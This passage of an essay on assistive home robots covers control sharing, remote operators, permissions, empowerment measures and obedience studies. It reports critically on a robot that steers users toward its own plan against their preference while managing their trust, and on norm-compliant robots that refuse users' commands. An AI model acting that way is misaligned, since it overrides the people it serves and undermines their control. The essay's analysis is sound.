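For each version, participants answered six questions on a five-point scale, about control, intention, predictability, free will, decision-making and responsibility. Yang and colleagues averaged the six answers and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts an average of 3.365 for the robot the user steers. It subtracts 0.865 if the robot acts autonomously and 1.996 if a third party programs or operates it. If both apply, it subtracts both and adds back 0.980, the interaction between the two.

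| Robot | Calculation | Predicted rating | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| User steers it | 3.365 | 3.37 | None |
| User programs it | 3.365 − 0.865 | 2.50 | 0.87 |
| Outside operator steers it | 3.365 − 1.996 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| Fully autonomous, on the manufacturer's program | 3.365 − 0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 | 1.48 | 1.88 |

Without the interaction, the fully autonomous robot would score about 0.50, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. With the interaction, the two losses overlap almost completely. When an outsider is in charge, whether the robot acts by itself changes the rating by only 0.115 (0.980 − 0.865). But when a robot acts by itself, letting the user program it instead of the manufacturer raises the rating by about 1.02 (1.996 − 0.980).

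If this is right, designers who want Joan to feel in control should let her teach the robot rather than concentrate on making it less autonomous. Still, 2.50 is below the midpoint of the scale, so programming the robot preserves only part of the feeling of control.

Trust matters too. In the model, participants whose comments showed trust in the third party gave ratings 1.250 higher. This puts a robot run by a trusted third party at about 2.62, slightly above the robot the user programs. Yang and colleagues regard the two as roughly equal, and doubt that people would trust an outsider with every household task. Joan, for example, might trust her daughter with the laundry but not with her letters.

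The exact figures shouldn't be relied on, because the participants were young and were imagining robots they had never used. The descriptions also differed in more than who was in charge. The robot the user taught came with a controller she could use to take over if she didn't like what it was doing. The fully autonomous one could start chores without a command, and the professional could log in whenever the robot was on. Any of these details might have affected the ratings, and with only four robots the model can't separate their effects. The ratings also measure the feeling of being in control, which Joan could have even if her daughter held a password Joan didn't know about.

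The participants also ranked the four robots for particular tasks. For watering plants and collecting the post, they mostly preferred a robot that worked by itself, whether they or the manufacturer had programmed it. For fetching their medicine after surgery or making a snack for a child with allergies, they overwhelmingly preferred to steer the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last. For feeding the dog and playing board games with their ill mother, they most often ranked steering it themselves first but disagreed about the order of the other options. One participant compared an outside operator to a pet sitter.

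This counts in favour of giving permission task by task, but Joan can keep the decision about her tablets without having to steer the arm. Her hands may be weak, and some participants ranked the robot they would steer lower because they doubted their ability to control it.

### Instructions from people outside the household

A robot may also follow instructions from people who have no particular interest in Joan. Some roboticists want robots to follow social norms, the patterns of behaviour people keep to because others expect them to. Coggins and Steinert (2023) argue in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* that norms are often a poor guide to good behaviour. Three of their objections concern who gets to decide.

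Coggins and Steinert start with the experts who would choose the norms. These experts will pick norms they consider good, and the robot will then impose them on people who never agreed to them. For example, a robot might ignore any command containing a swear word, or a medical robot might tell patients to lose weight without consulting them. Coggins and Steinert call this paternalism, though the label fits the medical robot better. A company that bans swearing to protect its brand isn't acting for the user's good, but the ban would still take away Joan's say over her own language.

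Letting users vote can leave 49% of them with a robot that behaves in a way they dislike, even though a vote seems fairer. It can also entrench a bad norm, such as racial segregation, which majorities of white Americans once supported. Norms also go out of date, sometimes within a few weeks, as handshaking did in Europe when Covid arrived. A robot that learned manners from old children's stories might pass on ideas about parenting that most parents have dropped. If it updated itself by watching people, it could mistake the first person to abandon a norm for someone being rude, or the reverse.

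Coggins and Steinert don't want researchers to give up. They suggest retraining robots on current material and involving users, including people from marginalised groups, in the design. Retraining would help with the problem of robots learning from old stories, but a robot would still have to tell whether someone who breaks a norm is being rude or the norm is changing.

A stronger reply is that a robot has to behave in some way, and following a norm is often better than having none. If Joan's robot knocks before it comes into the bathroom, it is following a norm that restricts only the robot, whereas a robot that won't respond until she says "please" is imposing a norm on her. The objection about paternalism applies mainly to norms imposed on the user. Majority rule is also less of a problem in a home with one resident, because the majority's view can be the starting setting and Joan can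 change it. In a care home where forty people share a robot, some residents will have to live with norms of politeness they wouldn't have chosen.

### Who may operate a robot sold in 2026

Remote operators like the one in the Washington survey already exist. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (October 2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, reported that 1X's humanoid NEO was on sale for $20,000 but worked under an operator in a virtual reality headset. 1X's product page, *NEO*, describes the robot as autonomous by default, with company operators as a backup. According to The Jerusalem Post, a company representative admitted that human operators would do most of the work at first.

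1X has promised owners considerable control over these operators. The Jerusalem Post reports that owners use an app to choose when an operator may take over and for which tasks, and can put areas of the home off limits and have the robot blur people's figures. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that operators connect only on request, that the owner can end a task at any time, and that the robot's ears light up blue during a session. According to a third-party listing, Robots in Life's *1X NEO by 1X Technologies*, the owner must approve each session. The operator in the survey could log in at will, so people might rate NEO's much stricter arrangement more highly.

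All these permissions belong to the owner, who may not be Joan. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) define "you" as the person who places the pre-order. If Joan's daughter placed it, she could approve a stranger's session in Joan's kitchen from an hour away. She could also steer the robot herself, since 1X advertises that owners can pilot it from anywhere with the app and a headset. Joan might see the ears turn blue, but she would need to know what the colour meant. An assessor should check whether the ears also light up when the owner is steering.

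The published documents don't settle what a resident who isn't the buyer may refuse. The pre-order terms don't mention remote operation. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers the website and customers' dealings with the company, but doesn't mention the robot's cameras or its operators. Buyers must accept separate terms of sale when they pay, and anyone assessing a NEO for someone like Joan should read those first. Blurring and off-limits rooms protect her from an honest operator but may do less against an intruder, and the company representative acknowledged to The Jerusalem Post that a security breach is always possible.

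### Permissions for Joan's household

Joan's robot needs an account in her name, even though her daughter paid for it. As long as Joan can make a decision, her instructions should take priority on anything that mainly affects her. Other people should have a power over the robot only if she gave it to them, knows they have it, and can take it back without their help. The exception is the manufacturer, which may set safety limits and repair urgent faults without asking her, but shouldn't use either to add new restrictions on her.

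Joan's daughter shouldn't gain control of the whole account because Joan is ill. If Joan is delirious for two days, someone with the authority to act for her may need to make a particular decision, such as whether to share the week's records with the hospital. In England and Wales, Joan can appoint an attorney for health and welfare in advance, but the attorney can make only the decisions she can't make herself. When Joan recovers, the robot should return control of each setting to her and show her what changed in the meantime.

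The table applies these rules to the settings most likely to cause an argument. On the first row, Joan gets her herring.

| Setting | Joan | Daughter | Doctor | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching food | Decides | May talk to Joan about it | May advise Joan | No say |
| Tablet reminders | Turns them on or off | May enter changes that Joan approves | Supplies the dose and times | No say |
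| Camera | Decides who may look and when | May look in at agreed hours, after the robot announces it | No access | Only for a repair Joan has approved |
| Remote steering | Approves each session and can end it | Only when Joan accepts | None | Only for the task Joan has named |
| Health records | Sees everything and chooses what to share | Gets fall alerts if Joan agrees | Gets tablet records if Joan agrees | None without Joan's agreement |
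| Blocking or holding her | May ask for it and cancel it | Can't turn it on | Can't turn it on | Can't turn it on |
| Speed and grip force | May lower them | Can't change them | Can't change them | Sets the maximum |
| Software updates | Accepts or refuses new functions | May explain them to her | No say | May fix urgent faults, and must tell her what changed |

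## Dividing control of a robot's movements

Even if Joan holds every permission in the household, the robot's arm may not go where she steers it. Some days she tells the robot to fetch a jar, and on others she guides the arm with a joystick because she wants to choose as she goes or likes doing it herself. But a joystick moves in only two or three ways, while a gripper can move along three axes and rotate around three, so she would have to keep switching the joystick from one set of movements to another. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), by Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, a man who had used an arm with no automation estimated that getting one piece of fruit to his mouth took him about 45 minutes.

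Shared control makes this easier by combining the user's commands with the robot's own. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace the term to work on space robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. In some versions the user and the robot take turns. In others they divide the work, so Joan might set the gripper's position while the robot sets its angle. Another version blends both commands into every movement, which makes it hardest to tell whose movement it is.

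### From a push to a movement

Suppose Joan is steering the gripper towards a shelf, with the herring straight ahead and the mustard off to the right. A typical blending system repeats four steps:

1. Joan pushes the joystick, which gives the gripper a direction and a speed.
2. The software compares her movements with the things she could be reaching for and picks the likeliest goal.
3. It works out its own command for reaching that goal, such as a straight line to the jar.
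4. It combines the two commands and sends the result to the arm.

The usual formula for the last step is:

output = α × robot + (1 − α) × user

α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the robot's share of control. At 0 Joan has plain remote control, and at 1 the robot's command replaces hers.

Now suppose she pushes right, towards the mustard, but the software has picked the herring, so its command is to move forward at the same speed. If α is 0.25, the output is one part forward to three parts right. The angle between this movement and her push is arctan(0.25/0.75), or about 18 degrees. The table gives the angle for other values of α and shows what happens when the robot's command is directly opposite to hers.

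| α | Angle away from Joan's push (robot's command at right angles) | Speed, compared with her command | If the two commands are opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 100% | Moves her way at full speed |
| 0.25 | 18° | 79% | Moves her way at half speed |
| 0.5 | 45° | 71% | Doesn't move |
| 0.75 | 72° | 79% | Moves the robot's way at half speed |
| 1 | 90° | 100% | Moves the robot's way at full speed |

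If Joan and the robot share control equally, the arm can come to a standstill, and if the robot has any larger share, the arm can move against her. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, proved that she can nearly always escape a standstill by pushing in a different direction. The exceptions are a robot that exactly cancels every possible push and one that takes full control and stays where it is. Apart from these cases, Joan can get the arm moving again, but it may not go where she wants.

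### How the software guesses the goal

The simplest guess is that Joan wants the object nearest the gripper, which is wrong whenever she wants something further away. Dragan and Srinivasa also describe a method that uses her whole path. For each object, it adds the length of her path so far to the shortest remaining distance to that object, and compares the total with the shortest path from the start. The bigger the detour, the less likely she is to be heading for that object.

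For example, suppose the herring is 50 cm from where the gripper started, and the path there through the gripper's present position is 60 cm long, a detour of 10 cm. For the mustard, the distances are 70 cm and 72 cm, a detour of 2 cm. Suppose also that Joan likes both jars equally, and that the likelihood of a goal shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 5 cm of detour. The herring then scores e^(−10/5), or 0.14, and the mustard e^(−2/5), or 0.67. The software gives the mustard a probability of about 83%, even though the herring is nearer.

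In Dragan and Srinivasa's data, this method identified the right object for much more of each movement than the nearest-object rule did. But it assumes that people move fairly directly, and some users in the study instead moved the arm one joint at a time. If Joan's hand shakes, she may also take a detour that has nothing to do with what she wants.

Designers usually let α rise with the software's confidence in its guess. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) concludes that α should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user. One simple measure of confidence in the goal is max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the gripper's distance from the predicted object and D is the distance at which confidence reaches zero. If D is 40 cm and α equals the confidence, the robot's share is 0.25 when the gripper is 30 cm from the jar and 0.75 when it is 10 cm away.

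This works well if the software has picked the right jar. If it hasn't, the robot pulls harder as the gripper gets closer to the wrong one. If Joan pushed right, the robot would deflect her push by 18 degrees at first and by 72 degrees near the herring, when she most needs to turn away.

### What a wrong guess costs

Dragan and Srinivasa measured this drawback with eight students, who moved a robot arm by moving their own bodies. The students had to grasp the farther of two objects, and the robot guessed which one they wanted. In "timid" mode, the robot's share of control grew with its confidence in that guess but never reached 1. In "aggressive" mode, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. The researchers also varied how hard the object was to reach and whether the robot's guess was right.

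Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. A wrong guess added 30 seconds, and the aggressive mode was 19 seconds slower overall. The researchers made the robot guess wrong half the time, which put the aggressive mode at an unfair disadvantage. They calculated that the aggressive mode would be faster if the robot guessed wrong less than 16% of the time. On hard tasks where the robot guessed correctly, the aggressive mode was faster for every student.

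Students mostly preferred the faster mode, but some preferred the timid mode on easy tasks even when it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's movements in aggressive mode without realising that they weren't in control. So a person can feel in control of an arm that isn't responding to her input, and an assessor who only asks Joan how she feels could miss this.

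Later systems offer several ways to limit the damage from a bad guess. The one in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) never lets α exceed 0.8, so the user always has some control, though it may not be much. If Joan pushes directly against an equally fast robot command when α is 0.8, the arm still moves in the robot's direction at 60% of full speed until her resistance lowers the software's confidence.

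A better safeguard is to treat Joan's resistance as evidence that the robot's guess is wrong. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), the robot hands control back when even the most likely goal doesn't explain what the user is doing. This could happen if Joan were trying to wipe the shelf, which isn't on the software's list of goals. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a paper on teaching robots by correcting them, gives the person more control when the person's command differs from the robot's, when the robot is uncertain, or when the person pushes hard. Relying on how hard she pushes may not suit Joan, since someone with weak hands may push gently even when they strongly disagree.

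The robot could also show Joan its guess, which users usually can't see. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) describes two displays. One draws a box around the object the robot is heading for, and the other marks every candidate, using colours and scores to show how confident the robot is in each. The single box may be enough for Joan, because it would let her correct the robot before the arm has gone far.

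### What help does to the feeling of control

Even when a robot correctly guesses what a person wants to do, her sense of agency may fall if it alters her movements to help her. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) tested this in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* with 24 people who used a joystick to bring a robot arm to an object. The software was given the correct object in advance, so wrong guesses could not affect the results. The joystick controlled when the arm moved and how fast, while the direction came from a blend of the participant's input and the software's.

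The participants tried α at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 without knowing the setting, and rated four statements, such as that the arm moved as if it was obeying their will. All four ratings fell as α rose, most clearly in the middle of the range. Going from 0 to 0.25, or from 0.75 to 1, made no statistically detectable difference. In a separate comparison, most people noticed a change of 0.2 in α but not one of 0.1.

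If these results hold for Joan, a designer could give her a little help with almost no loss to her sense of control. Raising the robot's share from 0.25 to 0.75 would reduce that sense far more, and leaving her the remaining quarter of the control might do little to preserve it.

People who felt more in control also took longer paths to the object. Across 120 trials, the correlation between sense of agency and path length was 0.52, a moderate relationship in which one measure accounts for about 27% of the variation in the other (0.52²). A higher α both straightened the path and lowered the ratings, so the correlation doesn't mean that feeling in control makes people steer badly. Some trials at high α combined a nearly ideal path with a rating above neutral, so the trade-off isn't fixed.

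Collier and colleagues also gave participants a dial for setting α themselves, and told them that time didn't matter. In 54% of 192 trials, the average setting was at or close to 0.5. In another 20% it was around 1, and in 5% it was exactly 0. The dial started at 0.5 every time, and in two thirds of trials the participant didn't move it while the arm was in use. Participants may have preferred equal shares, or they may have been too busy steering to change the setting. Starting the dial at a different point for each person would help separate these explanations.

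The participants were mostly young, and Collier and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to disabled people. Dae-Jin Kim and colleagues (2012) studied people with spinal cord injuries, who used a robotic arm for three weeks with either manual control or full automation. Collier and colleagues report that automation took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control.

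In an experiment by You and Hauser, however, users preferred to click on a goal in a simulation and let the robot do the rest. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that the tasks explain the difference. You and Hauser's task was complicated, and automation saved a lot of time. Kim and colleagues' users were grasping objects, which took about as long with or without automation, so they had little to gain from giving up control.

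*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) found the same tension within one group of users. The robot chose movements that would help across all the goals the user might have, rather than assuming a single goal. People finished faster and with less input than with ordinary blending, but their ratings were mixed because some minded losing control.

### Help that preserves agency

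Automation doesn't always reduce people's sense of agency. Collier and colleagues cite four studies in which it stayed the same or increased. In one, by Inoue and colleagues, people credited themselves with improvements that came from a computer's help, even when they knew it was helping. In another, by Wen and colleagues, help with slowing down eased the trade-off between driving well and feeling in control.

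One explanation is the comparator model, in which people feel in control when what happens matches what they expected. If Joan expects the arm to copy her hand, any deflection will feel wrong, but if she expects the mustard to arrive, she may hardly notice a deflection that brings it sooner. Collier and colleagues assume that users expect the arm to copy their hand, and propose using the angle between the user's command and the arm's actual movement as a rough, continuous measure of lost agency. In their data, larger angles went with lower ratings.

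The formula suggests why slowing may be easier to accept than steering. If the robot's command is zero, the output is (1 − α) × user, so at an α of 0.5, Joan goes where she pointed at half speed. But the angle stays at zero however much the robot slows her down, even to a stop, so an assessor should record lost speed as well as changes of direction.

Slowing and steering matter more when the user is sitting in the machine. Designers have divided control of wheelchairs in several ways. In some wheelchairs, the user controls the speed and the software controls the heading, while in others the software blends movements that avoid obstacles into the user's commands. Tom Carlson and Yiannis Demiris tested a wheelchair that adjusted the driver's commands when necessary. Participants had several collisions on a set route without these adjustments, which made their driving safer and let them pay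 less attention to it.

That is a gain for someone who tires easily, or who would otherwise need a companion to go out. But a wheelchair that stops for every obstacle can't pull up to a dining table, so its user can't choose where to sit. A trial that counted only collisions would record this as a success. It should also count how often the chair stopped or turned when the driver had good reason to go on, and measure how long she then took to reach her destination.

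### Control at mealtimes

A person being fed by a robot arm can give up control of the arm's path and still make the decisions that matter to her. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, ten people with limited movement ate fruit from a fork held by a robot arm, and eight more people watched videos of an actor using the system. In the low-autonomy version, the people eating chose how the fork should pick up the fruit, how it should approach their mouths, and when. Other versions automated one of these choices. In every version, the robot planned and carried out the movements.

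The researchers found no statistically significant differences in preference between the levels of autonomy. Participants agreed that the low-autonomy version took more effort than full automation, but they were still willing to use it every day. Automating a single choice didn't noticeably reduce the effort. The study had too few participants to rule out a real preference in either direction, but its results count against assuming that people welcome every increase in automation.

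Individual answers differed considerably. One man with a very high spinal injury wanted to give a single command and leave the rest to the robot, but added that "what I do want to control is the speed". Another liked the automatic version but suggested that the robot ask him how to proceed if something went wrong. On average, participants said they could tolerate the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and failing to deliver it properly about 25%. Nobody noticed a deliberate extra delay of five seconds before the robot approached.

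Such answers suggest asking Joan which decisions she wants to make, rather than how autonomous the robot should be. She may care about the order in which she eats her dinner but not about the angle of the fork.

A later system from the same laboratory gave users much more control over what to do when automation failed. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, who describe it in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025), designed it with two disabled "community researchers". Users pick each bite by touching a picture of the plate. They can pause the arm at any time, choose what it does next, or steer it themselves. They can also change how fast it moves near their mouth, how close it comes, and where it waits between bites.

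Five users and one of the community researchers, a man with quadriplegia, each used the robot to eat a meal on a university campus. They generally rated it above their human carers for control and independence, although each bite took one to nearly two and a half minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. The community researcher then used the robot at home for ten meals over five days.

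He had problems at home that hadn't come up in the laboratory. Reflections from his forehead interfered with the face detector, and he didn't want the fork coming near his eyes by mistake. So he chose a waiting position from which turning a single joint would bring the fork to his mouth, which let him deliver each bite himself with one button. When the robot couldn't plan a way to the food, he sometimes moved the arm part of the way and let the software finish. He found the robot empowering despite the delays, saying, "It'll take me 3 times as long, but I'm not going to be frustrated".

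The study covers only one man, who helped design the robot and is an author of the paper. Researchers also set up the robot before every meal. One of his carers pointed out that on a rushed morning they would feed him themselves rather than set it up. Unlike a laboratory comparison of fixed settings, though, the study could show that the amount of control he wanted changed from bite to bite, depending on what had just gone wrong, and that he needed both automation and a way to bypass it.

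It also fits what patients in the Barcelona palliative care hospital enjoyed about being fed by a robot, which was more about company than control. The American user liked it best at dinner, while watching a film or with a carer eating beside him. He stopped trying to work while he ate because using the robot took too much of his attention.

Studies of shared control usually have small samples. Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024. In 41 of them, fewer than two people tried the system, and the median among the rest was ten. A manufacturer that cites such a study as proof that users prefer its settings is relying on very few users.

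### When the robot has a better plan

So far the robot has tried to help with whatever Joan wants. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) instead describe a robot that guides the user towards a more effective strategy, sometimes against the user's preference, while trying to keep the user's trust. It estimates how willing the user is to adapt, so that it can push for its own plan when the user is likely to go along and give way otherwise.

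This may be reasonable when the robot and the user are both trying to get a table through a door and the user hasn't seen the easier way. But it makes the robot directive, even without speaking. If the "better" strategy for Joan's dinner is to steer her spoon away from the salty soup, the blending formula becomes a means of paternalism that is hard to notice, because she might attribute the movement to her own shaky hand. A person who adapts easily would also have less control over the outcome than a stubborn one.

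The robot should therefore help with the goal Joan has chosen, and tell her if it has a better plan. Whether a movement helps or interferes depends more on whose goal it serves than on the size of α. A robot with a high α serves Joan's choice if it takes her quickly to the mustard, but even with a low α it works against her choice if it keeps nudging her towards the low-salt option.

### Keeping the user's options open

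In another approach, the robot tries to increase what the person can do by her own actions, without guessing her goal. Researchers measure this with a quantity called empowerment. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the example of someone facing a hallway blocked by heavy objects. The robot could carry her to the other end, or it could clear the way and let her walk.

Empowerment is the channel capacity between a person's actions and what happens afterwards. Channel capacity comes from information theory, where it measures how much information a line can carry. Here the "line" is the world, including the robot, and the measure is how much difference her choice of action could make to the outcome:

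empowerment = max over p(A) of I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A stands for her actions and S for the state they lead to. H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about that state before we know what she does, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know. The difference is the mutual information, I(A; S), which measures how much we learn about the state from knowing her actions. "Max" means that we calculate it for the pattern of actions, p(A), that makes it largest. We use this pattern only to score her situation, not to predict her behavior.

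If every action has one certain result, a person's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes they can bring about. Suppose Joan can put her cup in any of eight places. Her empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the robot parks where it blocks four of them, her empowerment falls to log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

Going from two places to one is also a loss of one bit, but it leaves her with no choice. An assessor should therefore consider how much choice remains as well as how much was lost.

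Empowerment also falls when the robot responds unreliably. Suppose Joan can tell the robot "left" or "right", and it does the opposite one time in ten. Her empowerment is then about 0.53 bits instead of 1. If the robot always puts the cup on the tray, whatever she does, her empowerment over the cup is zero, even though a count of the free places would still give eight.

Du and colleagues used a simulation to compare the method with goal-guessing. A simulated person was trapped in a grid by blocks too heavy for them to move, but a robot could move the blocks. They ran 100 trials of each version. The results below are for a person starting in the centre of the grid, and the average number of steps excludes failed trials.

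| Robot's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every space as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Guessing was best when the robot had a short, correct list of goals. When it didn't, the robot sometimes put a block on top of the real goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the robot no new information, so neither of them moved again. The empowerment method avoided this, but the person needed more steps. In a home, where the list of things someone might want is long and never complete, this reliability could be worth the extra steps.

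Du and colleagues also tested the idea with people landing a simulated spacecraft. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the software used a rough substitute, the spread of the states the craft could end up in. The software learned to keep the craft steady, and people landed it successfully more often. A steadier craft gives the pilot more choice about where to go, much as a steadier walking frame would give Joan.

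*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses a variant called effective empowerment, which drops the maximum and measures the information in what the person actually does. This is easier to learn from behaviour, but it can give odd results for people with settled habits. If Joan always puts her cup by the window, her actions are completely predictable and carry no information, so her effective empowerment over the cup is zero. A robot that tried to raise this score might disturb a routine she likes.

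### What empowerment leaves out

A robot that gives one person more options may take options from others who live in or visit the house. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), by Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, tested this in grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The assistant learned to maximise the user's effective empowerment. The researchers then checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random.

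This happened in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the conditions. The assistant could do it without any hostile aim, by pushing a box out of the user's path and into the bystander's. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm, and the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same. These were simulations with simple rules, so the percentages don't predict how often Joan's robot would block her daughter's way. But the simulations do show that a robot can harm one person by faithfully serving another, which matters even more in a shared care home.

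*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) adds that the standard measure, channel capacity, provides no way to combine several people's empowerment, and doesn't account for the limits of human reasoning or whether people reach their goals. It assumes that Joan could make the best possible use of every action. If the robot gave her a remote control with sixty buttons, her score would go up, even though she might find it harder to get her tea. The paper proposes instead measuring people's power to achieve whatever they might want, and distributing that power fairly among them and over time.

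*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) connects the two kinds of measure. Its version of empowerment lets each action depend on what has happened so far, as real actions do, and adds up the bits over a period. The total can then be compared with the number of bits needed to pick out one of a person's possible goals, which is log₂ N for N equally likely goals. Eight such goals need 3 bits, so if Joan's actions can carry only 2, she can't reliably single out the one she wants.

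These refinements don't settle which options are worth having. Raz's man in the pit would score higher if he had a hundred ways to scratch his ear, but he would be no better off. Joan's lock on the biscuits lowers her empowerment, at least for the evening, so a robot that aimed only to raise the score would refuse to lock the cupboard for her. Empowerment is useful as a warning that a robot is closing off options when nobody has decided that it should. It's less suitable as the robot's only aim, because a person may have good reasons to want fewer options.

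### Choosing who sets the robot's share

A designer who blends commands can fix α in advance, tie it to the software's confidence, or let the user set it. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, combined the last two. Their software raised α with its confidence, but users adjusted how α rose by saying "more", "less" or "a little more". An operator translated these requests into three numbers: the confidence levels at which help began and reached its maximum, and the maximum itself.

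Seventeen people tried it, four of them with spinal cord injuries, and all of them found a setting they were satisfied with, usually in about ten minutes. In 7 of 34 rounds, the setting they chose was slower than the maximum help, which they had already tried. When they adjusted it for a second task, the injured users asked for more help on average and the uninjured users asked for less, even though this made the uninjured users perform worse. Four injured people are too few to generalise from, but the result is a reason not to set α for disabled people by testing it on students.

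A fixed share is the most predictable of the three, and it may suit a simple task that hardly changes, such as steadying a spoon. It isn't working if Joan fights the robot on easy movements and still struggles with hard ones, or if her strength has changed since someone set the share.

Confidence-based control suits tasks with a few clear goals, where the robot can help more as its confidence in the user's goal increases. It typically fails when the robot is confident about the wrong goal. You can tell this is happening when Joan keeps pushing one way while the arm goes another and the robot's share of control stays high. Dragan and Srinivasa found that software can detect this early, because users quickly push back when the robot heads for the wrong object. A robot that records such a struggle and doesn't yield has a fault, even if it eventually delivers the jar.

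Letting the user set the robot's share of control is the best way to find out how much help she wants, provided that she can change the setting without putting down what she is holding. Joan could sensibly set the maximum and let the robot vary its share below that according to its confidence, with plain remote control always available. A setting that never changes is a sign of failure, so if her dial is still at the factory setting after a month, someone should ask her whether she likes it there or didn't know she could turn it.

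## Allowing for people's readiness to obey robots

When the robot tells Joan to get down from the chair and she does, an observer can't tell why. She may have thought about the wobble and agreed, assumed that the robot knows more about falls than she does, or obeyed while still wanting the jar. Advice ranks low on the intervention ladder because people can easily refuse it, but that gives them little protection if they seldom refuse.

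Her reasons for obeying matter because they affect her freedom differently. If a good argument changes her mind, she has lost nothing. Trusting a mistaken robot could hurt her, though she would be doing what she thought best. Obeying against her own wishes is the clearest loss of freedom. Experiments have measured all three, which is one reason their results seem to conflict.

### A tedious job

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, tested whether a robot could keep people at a boring task after they wanted to stop. Cormier and a co-author, James Young, describe the procedure in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). Participants changed file extensions from .jpg to .png for up to 80 minutes. The researchers told them three times, twice aloud and once in writing, that they could leave whenever they liked. For half of them,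 the experimenter was an actor in a lab coat, and for the rest it was a Nao, a 58 cm humanoid robot with a childlike voice.

Participants who tried to quit heard up to four prods, starting with "Please continue" and ending with the statement that the experiment required them to continue. The session stopped only if they still insisted. With the actor, 86% of participants worked to the end, compared with 46% with the robot. People argued with the robot and offered it compromises. Some carried on even though they thought it might be broken.

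The participants may not have been obeying the robot itself. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the researchers' suggestion that participants may have shifted the authority from the robot to a person. Someone who thinks the university needs the files would probably stay even if a much simpler machine gave the instructions. Later work from the same laboratory fits this reading. In *Please continue, we need more data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) compared robots with different bodies and found that the type of body didn't affect obedience. They suggest that the status people give the robot may matter more.

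A Polish team has since repeated the experiment with Pepper, a larger humanoid. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap, with 63% obeying the robot and 75% obeying a person. But people did less work for the robot. The team's university, SWPS, reports that participants renamed an average of 224 files for the robot and 355 for the person, and took an average of 82 seconds per file for the robot, compared with 23 for the person. If everyone in the robot's group had taken 82 seconds per file, they would have renamed only about 100 files each, so a few people probably dawdled for most of the session. Joan could resist in the same way, by agreeing to the robot's exercises and then just waving one arm.

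A harder task gave a similar ranking. In the two experiments of *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021), people practised finding military vehicles in blurry radar images, with a coach called Alex. They saw a fake score indicating that they were good enough to take the test, but whenever they asked to move on, the coach urged them to keep practising. In the fourth and last prompt, the coach admitted that their performance was sufficient but said it was "absolutely essential" to continue.

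Sixty civilians kept practicing for about 21.5 minutes after first asking to stop when the coach was human, and for a little under 10 minutes when it was a robot. Among 91 US Air Force cadets, the times were nearly 28 minutes with the human coach and between 8 and 11 with the robots. A converted robot vacuum cleaner was about as effective as a small humanoid, and a robot about six feet tall was no more effective than either. Unlike Maj and colleagues' participants, these people worked as carefully for a robot as for a person. There was no group without a coach, however, so some of the extra practice under a robot may have come from an ordinary wish to pass the test.

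### Electric shocks

In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, a researcher told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a learning task. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that, and many continued. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) ran a milder version in which 20 people took instructions from a professor and 20 from a robot, and found no difference in obedience between the two groups.

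Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 18 people in each group pressed all ten buttons, the last of them for a supposed 150 volts. The two who defied the professor stopped at buttons 7 and 9, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at button 8.

This doesn't establish that robots have as much authority as professors. When 18 out of 20 people obey, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%, so people may obey robots either more or less often than they obey professors. Nearly everyone obeyed the professor, so the robot could hardly have gotten more people to obey. Participants may also have trusted the university not to let a robot injure anyone, just as they might have trusted it to supervise the professor.

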